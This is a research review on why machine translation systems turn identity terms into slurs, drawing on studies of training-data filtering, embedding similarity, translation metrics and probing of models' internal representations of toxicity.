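Dale and colleagues tested several detectors on 18 translation directions, using human labels and a smaller version of the system from the 2022 test. Across all the directions, the probability that the system gave its own output was a more reliable sign of hallucination than ALTI, the family of methods that includes ALTI+. Earlier work on one language pair had favoured ALTI. Xu and colleagues had found that this probability did no better than guessing on their two language pairs, so neither signal seems to work everywhere.

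These studies mostly concern whole sentences or long passages in which the translation no longer corresponds to the source. They are weak evidence about identity terms, where the usual error is a single slur in an otherwise accurate sentence.

### Translations that change with the noun

The 2022 researchers also asked whether the translation of a descriptor stayed the same when the noun beside it changed. For each language, descriptor and template, they collected the translations of the descriptor across 30 nouns and calculated the Gini impurity. If *p*ₖ is the share of the nouns that produce translation *k*, then:

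*G* = 1 − Σₖ *p*ₖ²

If "queer" has the same translation beside every noun, *G* is 0. If it is translated as one neutral word beside half the nouns and as one slur beside the other half, *G* is 0.5. If it has a different translation beside each of the 30 nouns, *G* is about 0.97.

The researchers looked particularly at cases where *G* was above 0.9, which requires at least 11 different translations of one descriptor, more than masculine and feminine forms alone would produce. But some of the variety may come from errors in matching words. Ferrando and colleagues tested the word-matching part of their method against human judgements for German and English. Its error rate was 38.8% on a standard measure, compared with 47.7% for raw attention weights, an older way of matching words.

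Toxicity was more common where the translation was unstable and the source contribution was below 40%. In this group, 0.60% of translations had a toxic word matched to the descriptor, compared with 0.30% of all translations. The group contained 11.0% of all translations but 22.3% of the toxic ones. The researchers found almost the same shares (11.4% and 22.4%) in 20 languages they had set aside, so the pattern is unlikely to result from their choice of thresholds.

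The pattern is also weak. More than 99% of the translations in the group contained no toxic word matched to the descriptor, and more than three quarters of the toxic translations were outside the group. The group's rate was 1.25 times the overall rate in the languages with the least toxicity and 1.82 times in those with the most. The researchers propose using the measure to explain toxicity, not to detect it.

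Instability suggests that several translations had similar probabilities, which makes it easier to understand than low source contribution. This seems to have happened with "queer" in French, where the system produced the slur in about 28% of the sentences. If the slur had been much more probable than the alternatives, the system would have produced it nearly every time.

### How a slur can win with 40%

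A slur can be the single most probable word even when the system gives most of the probability to neutral words as a group. In the invented example below, each column shows the probabilities for translating "queer" in an otherwise identical sentence.

| Candidate translation | "a queer parent" | "a queer grandparent" |
|---|---|---|
| A slur for gay men | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| The borrowed word "queer" | 0.25 | 0.35 |
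| The ordinary word for "gay" | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The word for "homosexual" | 0.15 | 0.15 |

For "a queer parent", the neutral words have a combined probability of 0.60. But the program compares translations individually rather than grouping similar ones, so it picks the slur, which has a probability of 0.40. When "grandparent" replaces "parent", a little of the slur's probability shifts to the borrowed word, and the slur no longer appears in the output.

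This could happen especially often when respectful vocabulary is new or changing. Arabic speakers, for example, have used both "mutahawwil" and the newer "abir" for a trans person. If a language has three competing respectful words and one well-established insult, the system is more likely to choose the insult. This would no longer be true if the insults also varied, as they do between Egypt and Morocco.

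Guerreiro and colleagues report a similar effect in ChatGPT, a general language model. Small changes to source sentences, such as misspellings, sometimes caused it to hallucinate. ChatGPT sampled its words partly at random, and when the researchers asked again, it usually produced a sound translation. A model that produces a bad translation may therefore still be able to produce a good one.

That result does not concern identity terms. Testing the explanation directly would require the probabilities of the slur and its neutral alternatives in sentences about queer people, which Costa-jussà and colleagues did not report. Even if the neutral words do split the probability, that would not explain why the slur gets as much as 40%.

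### The training-text explanation

The usual answer is the text from which the system learned. Google blamed "existing translations on the web" in 2015, and a fuller version of the argument has three premises:

1. On the web, identity terms often occur in pornography and abuse.
2. Filters that remove such text also remove many ordinary uses of the same terms.
3. A translation system learns to prefer the pairings that remain.

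The best evidence for the first two premises comes from audits of web text in a single language. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a collection of English web pages used to train language models. C4's makers had removed every document containing a word from a list of "bad" words, which was originally written to filter a search engine's suggestions. Among the identity terms in the audit, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed along with the documents.

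Dodge and colleagues then read a random sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. The list of bad words includes "sex", which may be why several of the harmless documents were about same-sex relationships. With a sample this small, the percentages could easily be ten points too high or too low.

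These figures also mean that most of the sampled documents were offensive or sexual. This is only weak support for the first premise, because the list had already selected documents with sexual or abusive words, so the sample is poor evidence about web pages that mention lesbians in general. Only about 31% of all the documents that the filter removed were in largely sexual groups. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics.

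The second premise is true of C4, but it supports the argument less than it appears to. A filter that removes some ordinary uses can still raise their share if it removes a larger proportion of the offensive ones. If 40 of 100 documents that mention "lesbian" are ordinary, and the filter removes 50 documents, of which 22% are ordinary (the audit's figure), then 29 ordinary documents and 21 offensive or sexual ones remain. The ordinary share rises from 40% to 58%. At the audit's rate, the ordinary share falls only if it started below 22%, and Dodge and colleagues do not report the starting share.

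The list also contains slurs, including "faggot", so the filter removes offensive as well as neutral terms. It would make slurs more likely in translations only if filtering were uneven across languages, for instance if a long English list removed ordinary pages about lesbians while a shorter list in another language missed local insults. Detecting this would require auditing more than one language.

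An audit of French web pages comes closer to showing a filter that removes harmless text. In *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus*, Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2022) used a list of adult websites, which schools use to block pornography, to label pages in OSCAR, a collection of web text in many languages. The list labelled 32,870 French documents as adult, and 1,063 of them, about 3.2%, came from the website of *Têtu*, a French LGBT magazine. The researchers checked the first 100 labelled documents and found 77 pornographic pages, 2 harmless pages from LGBTQI+ sites and 21 other mistakes.

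Abadji and colleagues also suspect that the list misses a lot of pornography, because earlier work had found more of it in OSCAR. Anyone who deletes the labelled pages could therefore lose a magazine's ordinary writing about gay people and keep pornography from unlisted sites. But OSCAR only labels these pages and lets users decide whether to delete them, and labelled documents make up less than 0.1% of the French collection.

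In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) found a similar imbalance in a collection of captioned images. A filter meant to keep only images that matched their captions well excluded material related to LGBTQ+ people at a higher rate, but kept many images from sexually explicit websites. This makes the French result seem less likely to be an isolated accident, although captions are very different from translations.

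### Evidence from paired sentences

Developers can train a translation system on single-language text through back-translation, in which they machine-translate the text and train on the resulting pairs. The NLLB team notes that web text contains a high proportion of pornographic and toxic material, and it filtered toxicity out of its back-translated data, an exception to its usual policy. But whether a system learns to translate "queer" as a slur depends more directly on the sentence pairs.

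*No Language Left Behind* reports how many words from its toxicity lists appeared in different sources of parallel text. Because the lists vary in quality, the team adjusted the non-English counts using Bible translations as a baseline. OpenSubtitles (film and television subtitles) and QED (subtitles for educational videos) had more potential toxicity in several languages. Sentence pairs that software had matched from web text had less.

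In many of the toxic pairs the team sampled, the two sides were not translations of each other. One side contained the offensive word, and the other usually had nothing corresponding to it. The team warns that training on such pairs can make a system more likely to add toxicity. It discarded pairs only if the two sides differed by more than one listed word, because a single listed word was less reliable evidence of toxicity. A pair with "queer" on one side and a single slur on the other could pass that filter.

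A system could also learn the wrong translation from accurate subtitles. If a bully in a film calls someone "queer", a good subtitler may use "marica" in Spanish. A system trained on many such scenes and few neutral uses, such as "queer parents", could learn "marica" as the usual translation. *No Language Left Behind* does not report how often this happens, since its figures cover offensive words in general.

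Guerreiro and colleagues traced some toxic output to particular training pairs. They studied M2M-100, an older family of systems that covers 100 languages. Toxic hallucinations occurred mostly when translating from English into languages with little training text. In Tamil, more than one hallucination in eight contained toxic text. Different models produced the same toxic phrases for unrelated source sentences, and larger models were not necessarily better. The researchers then searched the web collections behind the training data and found translations that matched the toxic output exactly. This is strong evidence that a system can repeat toxic training text, but their examples were hallucinations, whereas translating "queer" as "marica" is a mistranslation.

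An experiment by Costa-jussà and colleagues supports the third premise more directly. They trained new systems without the training pairs that were more toxic on one side than the other, and these systems produced far fewer toxic translations in all eight languages tested. The experiment did not separate identity terms from other words. Researchers could settle the question for "queer" by finding every training pair that contains the word and counting how often each translation appears.

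### Nonsense words as a test

Abusive training text is probably not the only cause of toxic translations. In the 2022 test, nonsense words, which have no history of abuse, produced toxic translations at a rate of 3.0%, twice the rate for sexual-orientation terms.

The comparison is less reliable than it looks, because the topic has only eight entries: "blicket", "stad", "mell", "coodle", "doff", "tannin", "fitch" and "tulver". Several are real words. Tannin is a substance in tea, to doff a hat is to remove it, and a fitch is a polecat. Costa-jussà and colleagues add that some of the eight exist in slang and some have toxic meanings. One word could also account for most of the result. If "doff" became toxic in 24% of its translations and the other seven never did, the average would still be 3.0%.

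Xu and colleagues give independent evidence that unfamiliar input can make a system produce unrelated text. After they removed a few letters from an English sentence about Republicans living abroad, the Chinese output described the right of website administrators to delete comments. But such failures are rare in languages with plenty of training text. When Guerreiro and colleagues made similar small changes, the large multilingual systems they tested hallucinated in fewer than 0.02% of cases on average for these languages. Unfamiliar input is therefore a poor explanation for a 28% error rate in French.

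Costa-jussà and colleagues found that the rarer terms ending in "-sexual" became toxic very often, possibly because of how systems process rare words. A system may have seen few examples of "demisexual", but it cuts rare words into pieces, and "sexual" is a familiar piece with many explicit associations. If the system translates the pieces separately, the result might contain a word from the toxicity lists, which include pornographic terms. The lists also include some body parts, which could similarly explain why "barrel-chested" became toxic more often than any other body-type term.

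"Gay" and "lesbian" are common words and are not made of misleading pieces. They were among the worst descriptors in both systems tested, whereas "doff" had an exceptionally high rate only in the larger one. This is weak evidence that the errors with common identity terms do not depend on an occasional bad guess. The system must have had many examples of these words, so the problem is more likely to be what those examples contained.

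## How a translation can be close in meaning and far more offensive

If "queer" appears mostly in abusive text in a system's training data, the system can learn a slur, such as the Spanish "marica", as its usual translation. That slur may still be close to "queer" in meaning. The usual measures of similarity in meaning, and many of the scores researchers use to judge translations, respond only weakly to offensiveness.

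### Why a slur lies close to its neutral counterpart

Language models learn what words mean from the words around them. Someone who had never seen the word "oboe" could learn a lot from sentences about people playing and tuning one, and would soon notice that "clarinet" appears in similar sentences. The distributional idea is that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Training gives such words similar embeddings.

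A slur and its neutral counterpart name the same people, so they appear in many of the same contexts. "Lesbian" and the insult "dyke" can both follow "My sister is a", and both occur near words such as "girlfriend". The slur probably occurs more often in threats and jokes, but much of the text around the two words is about the same subject.

Researchers usually compare two embeddings using cosine similarity, which depends on their directions and not their lengths. For embeddings *a* and *b*:

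cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Here |*a*| is the length of *a*, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) explains that a value near 1 means the embeddings are similar, and 0 means they are at right angles.

Suppose an embedding has only three numbers, which measure how strongly a word suggests sexuality, a person and an insult. A neutral identity term might be (0.9, 0.4, 0.1) and a slur for the same group (0.9, 0.4, 0.6). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 0.81 + 0.16 + 0.06 = 1.03. Dividing this by the product of the two lengths, about 0.99 and 1.15, gives a cosine of about 0.90, even though the insult value is six times higher for the slur. A harmless noun such as "cyclist", at (0.1, 0.9, 0.1), has a cosine of only 0.51 with the neutral term.

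This closeness matters when the decoder chooses a word. In a typical system, the decoder multiplies its last list of numbers by each candidate's embedding, adds up the results and converts the totals into probabilities. If the list is (2, 1, 0), the neutral term and the slur both score 2.2, so they are equally likely. If the list is (2, 1, −1), the scores are 2.1 and 1.6, which give the neutral term a probability of 62% and the slur 38% when these are the only candidates. The model therefore has to learn both to identify the right group of people and to choose a word that is not an insult when the sentence is an ordinary one.

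*Modeling Profanity and Hate Speech in Social Media with Semantic Subspaces* (Hahn, Ruiter and colleagues, 2021) used between 15 and 111 directions to represent profanity in 300-dimensional German word embeddings. The nearest neighbours of an insult were mostly misspellings and compounds of the same insult. Neutral words such as "Mann" ("man") became the nearest neighbours of "Arschloch" ("asshole") only after the researchers removed the profane directions. A neutral counterpart can therefore be close to an insult without being the closest word.

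Political phrases can have a high cosine similarity even when they differ in tone. Webson, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?*, trained embeddings on speeches in the US Congress and on partisan news. The two phrases in the title refer to the same people, but the second is much more hostile. Their cosine similarity was between 0.81 and 0.96, depending on the training text. For "estate tax" and "death tax", two names for the same tax, it was between 0.89 and 0.96.

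The embeddings still contained information about the difference. Webson and colleagues trained one network to keep what a phrase refers to and another to keep what its use suggests about the speaker's party. In the version trained on the most speeches, the cosine similarity between "undocumented workers" and "illegal aliens" rose from 0.95 to 0.98 in the first network's output and fell to −0.33 in the second's. The method was not reliable for every pair, and in a version trained on fewer speeches, the second network's vectors for these two phrases moved closer together.

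"Gay" and "homosexual" are also close in meaning but differ in their associations. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* (2020) compared the two words' neighbours in embeddings trained on *The New York Times*, leaving out other LGBTQ terms because they were so common among the neighbours of both. In 2015, the remaining neighbours of "gay" included "marriage", "couples" and "equality", while those of "homosexual" included "pedophilia", "bestiality" and "adultery". The cosine similarity between the two words would not show this difference.

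### Related, high-scoring and acceptable

People who call a translation "close" may be making any of three claims:

- The original word and the translated word are related in meaning.
- The translation gets a good score from an automatic metric.
- The translation is acceptable in its setting.

Most metrics compare a machine translation with a reference, which is usually a human translation of the same sentence. BLEU counts the word sequences the two translations share, METEOR also gives credit for synonyms, and BERTScore compares the embeddings of their words.

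A translation can score poorly even when its words are related to those in the reference. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (Saadany and Orăsan, 2021) gives an example in which the reference begins "Sweetie like clouds" and the translation begins "My love is like clouds". "Sweetie" and "my love" are related, and the annotators accepted the sentiment, but the translation's BERTScore was only 0.52. A translation of another sentence scored 0.89 despite replacing "happiness" with "anger".

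A translation can score well and still be unacceptable. Suppose the reference is "My sister is a lesbian". "My sister is a dyke" shares four of its five words with the reference, or 80%, while "My sister is gay" shares three of its four, or 75%. A metric that counts matching words would score the insult above an acceptable paraphrase, and counting longer sequences would widen the gap.

Whether a translation is acceptable also depends on the speaker and the source sentence. "My sister is a dyke" is a serious error if the original was neutral, but it could be a good translation if the original used a reclaimed word.

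### How metrics treat a wrong key word

Saadany and Orăsan tested this weakness by editing 100 restaurant reviews. In one version they changed a word without affecting the sentiment, and in another they changed a word to reverse it. The average scores for the two versions differed by no more than 3 points out of 100 on any of the three metrics.

| Change to "Their pizza is the best, if you like thin crusted pizza" | BLEU | METEOR | BERTScore |
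|---|---|---|---|
| "crusted" becomes "layer" | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| "best" becomes "worst" | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

BLEU treats all words alike, so an error in "best" lowers the score about as much as an error in "crusted". BERTScore distinguishes poorly between opposites such as "great" and "terrible", because they occur in similar contexts and therefore have similar embeddings. It is likely to have the same problem with a slur and its neutral counterpart.

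Results on real translations were more mixed. When English tweets were translated into four other languages and back, BERTScore fell as sentiment errors increased, but METEOR's average scores were similar for good and bad translations. *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (2021) compared metrics with human judgements of 400 translated tweets, 300 of which had serious sentiment errors. BLEU's correlation with those judgements was only 0.16, and the other two metrics did better.

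Newer metrics are trained on human ratings and agree with people more often. Alastruey and colleagues measured how closely various metrics' rankings of translations matched those of human judges, with 1 as perfect agreement. BLEU averaged 0.32. The best result, 0.52, came from their own metric, BLASER 3, combined with a check that the translation was in the right language.

They also manually compared the metrics' scores with human judgements for translations between Swedish and English and between Italian and Romanian. The metrics usually agreed with people, especially about obvious hallucinations and reversed meanings. The agreement was better than in the 2021 results with "best" and "worst", although the sentences were different.

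The metrics did worse when one important word was wrong and the rest of the sentence was right. For example, a Swedish sentence about a cucumber growing bigger was translated into an English sentence about a tomato. The team's guidelines call for a low score because crucial information is wrong, but the metrics did not lower their scores accordingly.

Some translations also got the register wrong. In one example, an English speaker says "Sorry man", and the Swedish translation leaves out "man", losing the informal address. Human judges gave the translation a very low score, but the metrics scored it much higher than the team expected. Register problems were much more obvious in translations out of English, which is also the direction of the main test of identity terms.

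Translating "lesbian" as a slur combines both difficulties, because it gets the social meaning of the most important word wrong. These examples involve vegetables and a friendly form of address, so they are only indirect evidence about slurs. A direct test could adapt Saadany and Orăsan's method by putting a slur in one copy of a good translation and a neutral synonym in another, then comparing the scores.

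### Toxicity and quality across languages

Offensive translations do not seem to be just a symptom of poor translation, since languages with better translations did not have clearly fewer of them. Costa-jussà and colleagues compared each language's rate of added toxicity with its score on chrF, which measures translation quality by counting short sequences of characters shared with a reference translation. The correlation was −0.06, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and −1 means that toxicity falls in a perfect straight line as quality rises. The 95% confidence interval, −0.23 to 0.12, is compatible with a weak relationship but not a strong one.

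This result is weak evidence about individual words. The test sentences had no human translations at the time, so the researchers took the quality scores from the formal sentences of FLORES-200. A system could translate those sentences well and still turn "queer" into a slur. The researchers also used only one overall toxicity rate for each language, which can hide a serious problem with one word, as it did in French.

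Both measurements are also rough. The toxicity rates depend on word lists of uneven quality, and chrF scores are hard to compare across writing systems. In the same paper's experiment on filtering training text, the unfiltered system scored 62.5 for Catalan and 17.4 for Simplified Chinese, and some of that gap probably comes from comparing an alphabet with Chinese characters. Random errors in either measurement would push the correlation towards zero, even if translation quality did affect toxicity.

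The paper gives a reason to suspect that it does. Four of the six languages with the highest toxicity rates are low-resource, meaning they have little parallel text, and translation into such languages is often poor.

The filtering experiment is better evidence that quality scores and toxicity don't always change together, because it compares systems within the same language, trained with and without the pairs in which one side was more toxic.

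| Language | Toxic translations, all pairs | Toxic translations, filtered | chrF, all pairs | chrF, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 1,167 | 129 | 50.7 | 50.2 |
| Catalan | 1,910 | 360 | 62.5 | 62.4 |
| Kinyarwanda | 3,697 | 70 | 47.4 | 47.0 |
| Spanish | 2,320 | 247 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| Western Persian | 700 | 80 | 48.2 | 48.3 |

In Spanish, the number of translations flagged as toxic fell by almost 90% with filtering, while chrF changed by 0.1. The quality score alone would have given no reason to choose the less toxic Spanish system. French was an exception, with chrF rising from 46.4 to 62.9. The quality scores again came from FLORES-200, so the experiment does not show how the toxic sentences themselves would have scored on chrF.

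### Does tone survive translation?

Recent research on sentiment, emotion and moral language gives a more favourable picture of machine translation, but older results were poor. *Is it Great or Terrible?* (2020) reports that, in earlier studies, sentiment after automatic translation matched human labels only about 60% of the time. *Evaluation of Chinese-English Machine Translation of Emotion-Loaded Microblog Texts* (2023) traced many errors to features of the text, including the words that carried the emotion. According to a summary of that study in *Beyond Semantics* (Wiśniewski and Czudy, 2026), Google Translate failed to preserve the emotion in more than half of the texts.

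Some change in tone is normal even when a person translates. *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation* (Comstock, Sharma and Belov, 2025) found that both human and machine translations moved towards the usual frequency of sentiment in the target language. Only the machine translations also narrowed the range of meanings, particularly among words related to knowledge. Because a shift in sentiment is not always a machine error, a test needs human translations to show how much change is normal.

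Wiśniewski and Czudy tested whether three small language models preserved the emotions in English Reddit comments when translating them. The models translated 7,386 comments into German, French, Spanish, Italian or Polish and then back into English. Classifiers trained on the original comments checked for 22 emotions before and after translation. The classifiers' average score fell by only 2.9 to 4.9 percentage points, depending on the model, the instructions and the classifier.

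The losses were larger for some emotions. In the worst combinations of model, language and classifier, the score fell by 21.8 points for desire, 17.5 for fear and 15.7 for anger. Asking the models to preserve emotion, tone and intensity made little difference on average, and two of the three models did slightly worse when asked. In one error, "Sad RIP" came back from Polish as "Garden RIP" because "sad" is also the Polish word for an orchard.

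This test is weak evidence about insults added to neutral text. The researchers removed comments labelled neutral, so they could not measure how often translation made such comments hostile. Translating back into English can also hide errors. If "queer" became "marica" in Spanish and then "queer" again in English, the result would match the original, although a Spanish reader would have seen an insult. This is plausible because WordReference lists "queer" as one translation of "marica".

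The most encouraging result comes from *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (Skórski, 2026), which used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to translate about 50,000 social media posts from English into Polish. People had already labelled the English posts for five moral themes: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The embeddings of a post and its translation had an average cosine similarity of 0.89, compared with about 0.30 for random pairs.

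Skórski then trained classifiers to detect each moral theme, some on the English posts and others on the Polish translations. The Polish classifiers usually scored only 0.01 to 0.02 lower than the English ones, and at most 0.047 lower, on the accuracy measure used for OmniTOX, where guessing scores 0.5. This is good evidence that translated posts can help researchers study moral language in Polish.

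The Polish classifiers' accuracy is weaker evidence that the people described would find the translations acceptable. The classifiers learned from the translations, using the English labels. If the system had consistently translated "gay" as a slur, a classifier could have learned to treat the slur as it would have treated "gay", with little loss of accuracy. No Polish speakers relabelled the posts, so a change in how readers would understand them could have gone unmeasured.

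The group of posts most relevant to slurs, which came from a collection of hate speech, was also the least informative. Classifiers trained on its embeddings scored between 0.51 and 0.60 even in English, little better than chance. When two classifiers can barely detect a theme, a small gap between their scores does not show that the theme survived translation.

Skórski found changes in register. A Reddit user asked about "sleeping with her", and the Polish translation used a much coarser verb for having sex. The instructions may have encouraged such errors. They required the model to preserve tone exactly and leave "smh" ("shaking my head") unchanged, but their sample translation of a tweet replaced "smh" with a phrase containing "kurwa", a vulgar Polish swear word.

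### A good average with a few bad words

Tone can survive across a large collection of texts while a few identity terms go badly wrong. Suppose that a collection has 50,000 posts, 200 of which contain "queer", and that a system translates the word as a slur in 28% of them, the approximate French rate from the 2022 test. That makes 56 insulting translations. If each slur lowers the cosine for its post by 0.10, the average for the collection falls by:

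56 × 0.10 / 50,000 ≈ 0.0001

An average of 0.89 would still round to 0.89. The insults would affect about 0.1% of all posts, but more than a quarter of those containing "queer".

Reading a random sample might not reveal the problem either. Skórski had Claude Sonnet, which had also produced the translations, check about 200 posts from each of ten groups, and it found no issues in 94.6% of them. A sample of 2,000 posts from the imaginary collection would contain only about two of the 56 insults. Even a reader who caught both would have little reason to suspect that one word was responsible. Someone who read all 200 posts containing "queer" would quickly see the pattern.

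## What the errors show about how models encode social meaning

When a system translates "queer" as "marica", it seems to have learned whom the word refers to but not that "marica" is an insult. This suggests more generally that translation models learn what words denote but miss their social meaning. Whether the errors support that conclusion depends on what social meaning is and how much a mistranslation reveals about the model.

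### What social meaning is

Social meaning is what a speaker's choice of words conveys about their background and identity. *On learning and representing social meaning in NLP* (Nguyen, Rosseel and Grieve, 2021) introduces it with the example of telling a friend "I'm not coming, pal", where "mate", "buddy" or "bruv" could replace "pal". Similarly, "I left the nappies in the boot" suggests a British speaker, and "I left the diapers in the trunk" an American one.

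Some social meanings are very local. In 1963, the linguist William Labov reported that fishermen on the American island of Martha's Vineyard who opposed the growth of tourism pronounced the vowels in "right" and "house" in their own way. Eckert (2012) argues that such variants have only loose meanings until speakers combine them into a style, and that speakers use them to create social meanings as well as to reflect existing ones. The activists of 1990 helped to create a new meaning for "queer" by using the word as a badge of pride.

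Linguists call the range of social meanings that a form can evoke its indexical field. Context determines which of these meanings a listener picks up. In experiments on American English, a speaker introduced as a professor sounded knowledgeable when saying "coming", while the same speaker introduced as an experienced professional sounded knowledgeable when saying "comin'". The indexical field of "dyke" includes contempt, pride and closeness between friends.

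For identity terms, the definition of social meaning has to cover the group named as well as the speaker, because a slur conveys an attitude toward that group. It also has to cover register, the way language varies between settings. Nguyen and colleagues treat register as a separate subject, but they add that linguists do not fully understand how it relates to social meaning. A translator can't separate the two, because replacing "lesbian" with a slur changes both.

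### What a model would have to encode

Nguyen and colleagues argue that, at a minimum, forms that differ in social meaning should not have the same representation, such as the same embedding, if social meaning matters to the task. Some developers deliberately give misspelled words nearly the same embeddings as the correct ones, which makes a system more reliable but also removes the casual tone of spellings such as "doin". Encoders trained to give a sentence and its translation similar embeddings could have a similar effect. If the parallel text pairs "queer" with a neutral word in some places and a slur in others, training may give all three words similar embeddings.

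Giving each word its own embedding is not enough to encode social meaning, because the same word can have different social meanings. For example, the representation of "dyke" should change when a lesbian uses the word for herself. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models can't learn social meaning from the surrounding text alone and also need information about the social situation.

A translation program usually receives only the text, with no information about the speaker, so a mistake with "She's a dyke" is poor evidence about what the model has encoded. "I love being a queer parent" is a fairer test because its wording rules out most hostile readings.

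In 2021 Nguyen and colleagues found no datasets for testing whether models represent social meaning. They suggested starting with spelling, since "doin" and "doing" have the same literal meaning. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) compared how people and language models respond to such variants. Identity terms are harder to test this way because a pair like "queer" and "marica" differs in literal meaning as well as social meaning.

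### From the output to the encoding

The argument that models miss social meaning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The system outputs a word with the right denotation and the wrong level of offence.
2. A system's output shows what it has encoded.
3. Therefore, the system has encoded the word's denotation but not its social meaning.

The first premise is true when a slur for lesbians replaces "lesbian". It is less accurate when "marica" describes a queer mother, and false for "seltsam", which has the wrong literal meaning but is not a slur.

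Even the clearest errors are inconsistent. In the 2022 test, the system translated "queer" into a toxic word in about 28% of the French sentences. If output simply shows what a system has encoded, this system had encoded the social meaning of "queer" in some sentences and not in others. That is possible, because representations vary with context, but it is a much weaker claim than saying the system lacks that meaning altogether.

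The second premise has a more serious problem, because a model can contain information that doesn't affect its choice of words. In the earlier example with three-number embeddings, the slur and the neutral term had different insult values, but they tied when the decoder's last list had a 0 in that position. Someone who saw only the output might wrongly conclude that the embeddings contained nothing about offence.

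Philosophers describe the same distinction in terms of information and use. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that smoke carries information about fire. A model's internal numbers carry information about offensiveness in a similar sense if we can predict from them which words are offensive. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a stricter standard from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, under which a system represents something only if it also uses the information to perform its task.

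Harding's standard would support a weaker version of the argument. The output may show that the system does not use the difference in offence when it translates a particular sentence, and so does not represent it for that task. But the same model might detect the insult when asked to moderate comments. *Representation in large language models* objects that building the task into the definition makes claims about representation less general, and so less useful as explanations. Whichever definition is better, missing information and unused information are different faults, because a developer would have to teach a model a distinction it lacks but could draw on one it already contains.

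The argument also overstates how much models encode about what these words refer to. A system trained on many examples that pair "queer" with "marica" could repeat the pairing while encoding very little about the people either word describes.

### Evidence that the information is present

Researchers often look for information in a model by training a probe, a small classifier, on the model's internal activations. A successful probe can prove less than it seems to. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, contextual embeddings contain as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence. In this sense, almost any model that processes a sentence containing a slur has information about the slur. Researchers can learn more by measuring how easily a simple classifier extracts that information and checking whether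 it takes the same form in different languages.

OmniTOX is in effect a probe, because its small network works on the embeddings of a fixed encoder. Alastruey and colleagues trained one variant on labelled sentences in English and Spanish only, then tested it on 30 languages. As with the full classifier, they measured accuracy by ROC AUC, the share of pairs of one toxic and one harmless sentence in which the classifier gives the toxic sentence the higher score. If it does so in five of six pairs, the ROC AUC is 0.83. The measure depends only on the order of the scores, so a classifier can do well in a language even if all its scores there are too high.

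The variant trained only on English and Spanish averaged 0.82, and the same design trained on all 30 languages averaged 0.85. Since labels in the other 28 languages added so little, most of what the classifier learned from English and Spanish must also apply to those languages, which suggests that the encoder represents toxic sentences in a similar way across languages. Scores for individual languages ranged from 0.62 to 0.97, but part of that range may be chance, since each of the 28 languages had fewer than 250 test sentences.

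The result has some bearing on translation because Alastruey and colleagues built one of their translation systems, OMT-NLLB, on the same encoder. That system therefore started with easily extracted information about whether a source sentence was toxic, though later training could have weakened it. The result is not evidence about the decoder, which has to distinguish a slur from a neutral word in the target language.

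*Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides evidence from inside general language models. The Qwen team, which develops the Qwen models at the Chinese company Alibaba, used sparse autoencoders to break down the models' internal numbers. In the smaller of the two models used for the toxicity tests, each layer describes a piece of text with a list of 2,048 numbers. A sparse autoencoder learns about 32,000 directions, called features, and approximates each list as a combination of a few of them:

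*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *h* is the layer's list, each *d* is a feature's direction, and each *a* is that feature's strength. Depending on the version, at most 50 or 100 strengths are above zero at any point in the text, which makes it easier to work out what each feature responds to.

To find features for toxicity, the team compared how often each feature *f* fired in toxic and clean texts:

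Δ(*f*) = P(*f* fires | toxic) − P(*f* fires | clean)

A feature fires in a text if its strength is above zero anywhere in that text. A hypothetical feature that fires in 70% of toxic texts and 10% of clean ones has a Δ of 0.60. At each layer, the team selected up to ten features with the highest Δ and classified a new text as toxic if any of them fired.

The team did this separately for 13 languages, using 4,000 texts per language to select features and another 1,000 to test them. In English, the best layer of each model scored above 0.90 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

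The selected features partly overlapped between languages, most of all in the middle layers and between similar languages, especially European ones. The team then tested the English features on the other languages. They worked well in Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and especially poorly in Amharic, a language of Ethiopia. The features transferred better in the larger model, which has 8 billion parameters.

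English toxicity was easiest to detect in the middle-to-late layers, so less overlap in the later layers does not mean the information is lost. By the time the model chooses a word, the information may take a form specific to each language. A model could then have good features for English insults and poor ones for Amharic insults.

*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) cites other studies that found directions for toxicity in embeddings. Together, these results make it unlikely that multilingual models encode only denotation. But neither OmniTOX nor *Qwen-Scope* tested identity terms on their own, and their methods could fail to separate the subject of a text from its tone. Suppose 30% of the toxic texts mention gay people but only 5% of the clean ones do. A feature that responds to any mention of gay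 people would have a Δ of 0.25, even if it fires equally for a slur and its neutral counterpart.

Webson and colleagues came closer to the right test. They trained networks on political language, and the networks distinguished two names for the same group of people by the names' associations. But the names were English phrases for immigrants, and the embeddings did not come from a translation system.

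### Three explanations of the errors

The evidence is compatible with three explanations of why a system replaces a neutral term with a slur:

- **Missing information:** the model has not encoded the difference in social meaning between the slur and the neutral word.
- **Unused information:** the model has encoded the difference, but it has too little effect on the translation.
- **Hostile usage:** the model has learned how most people in its training text use the source word, and most of them use it as an insult.

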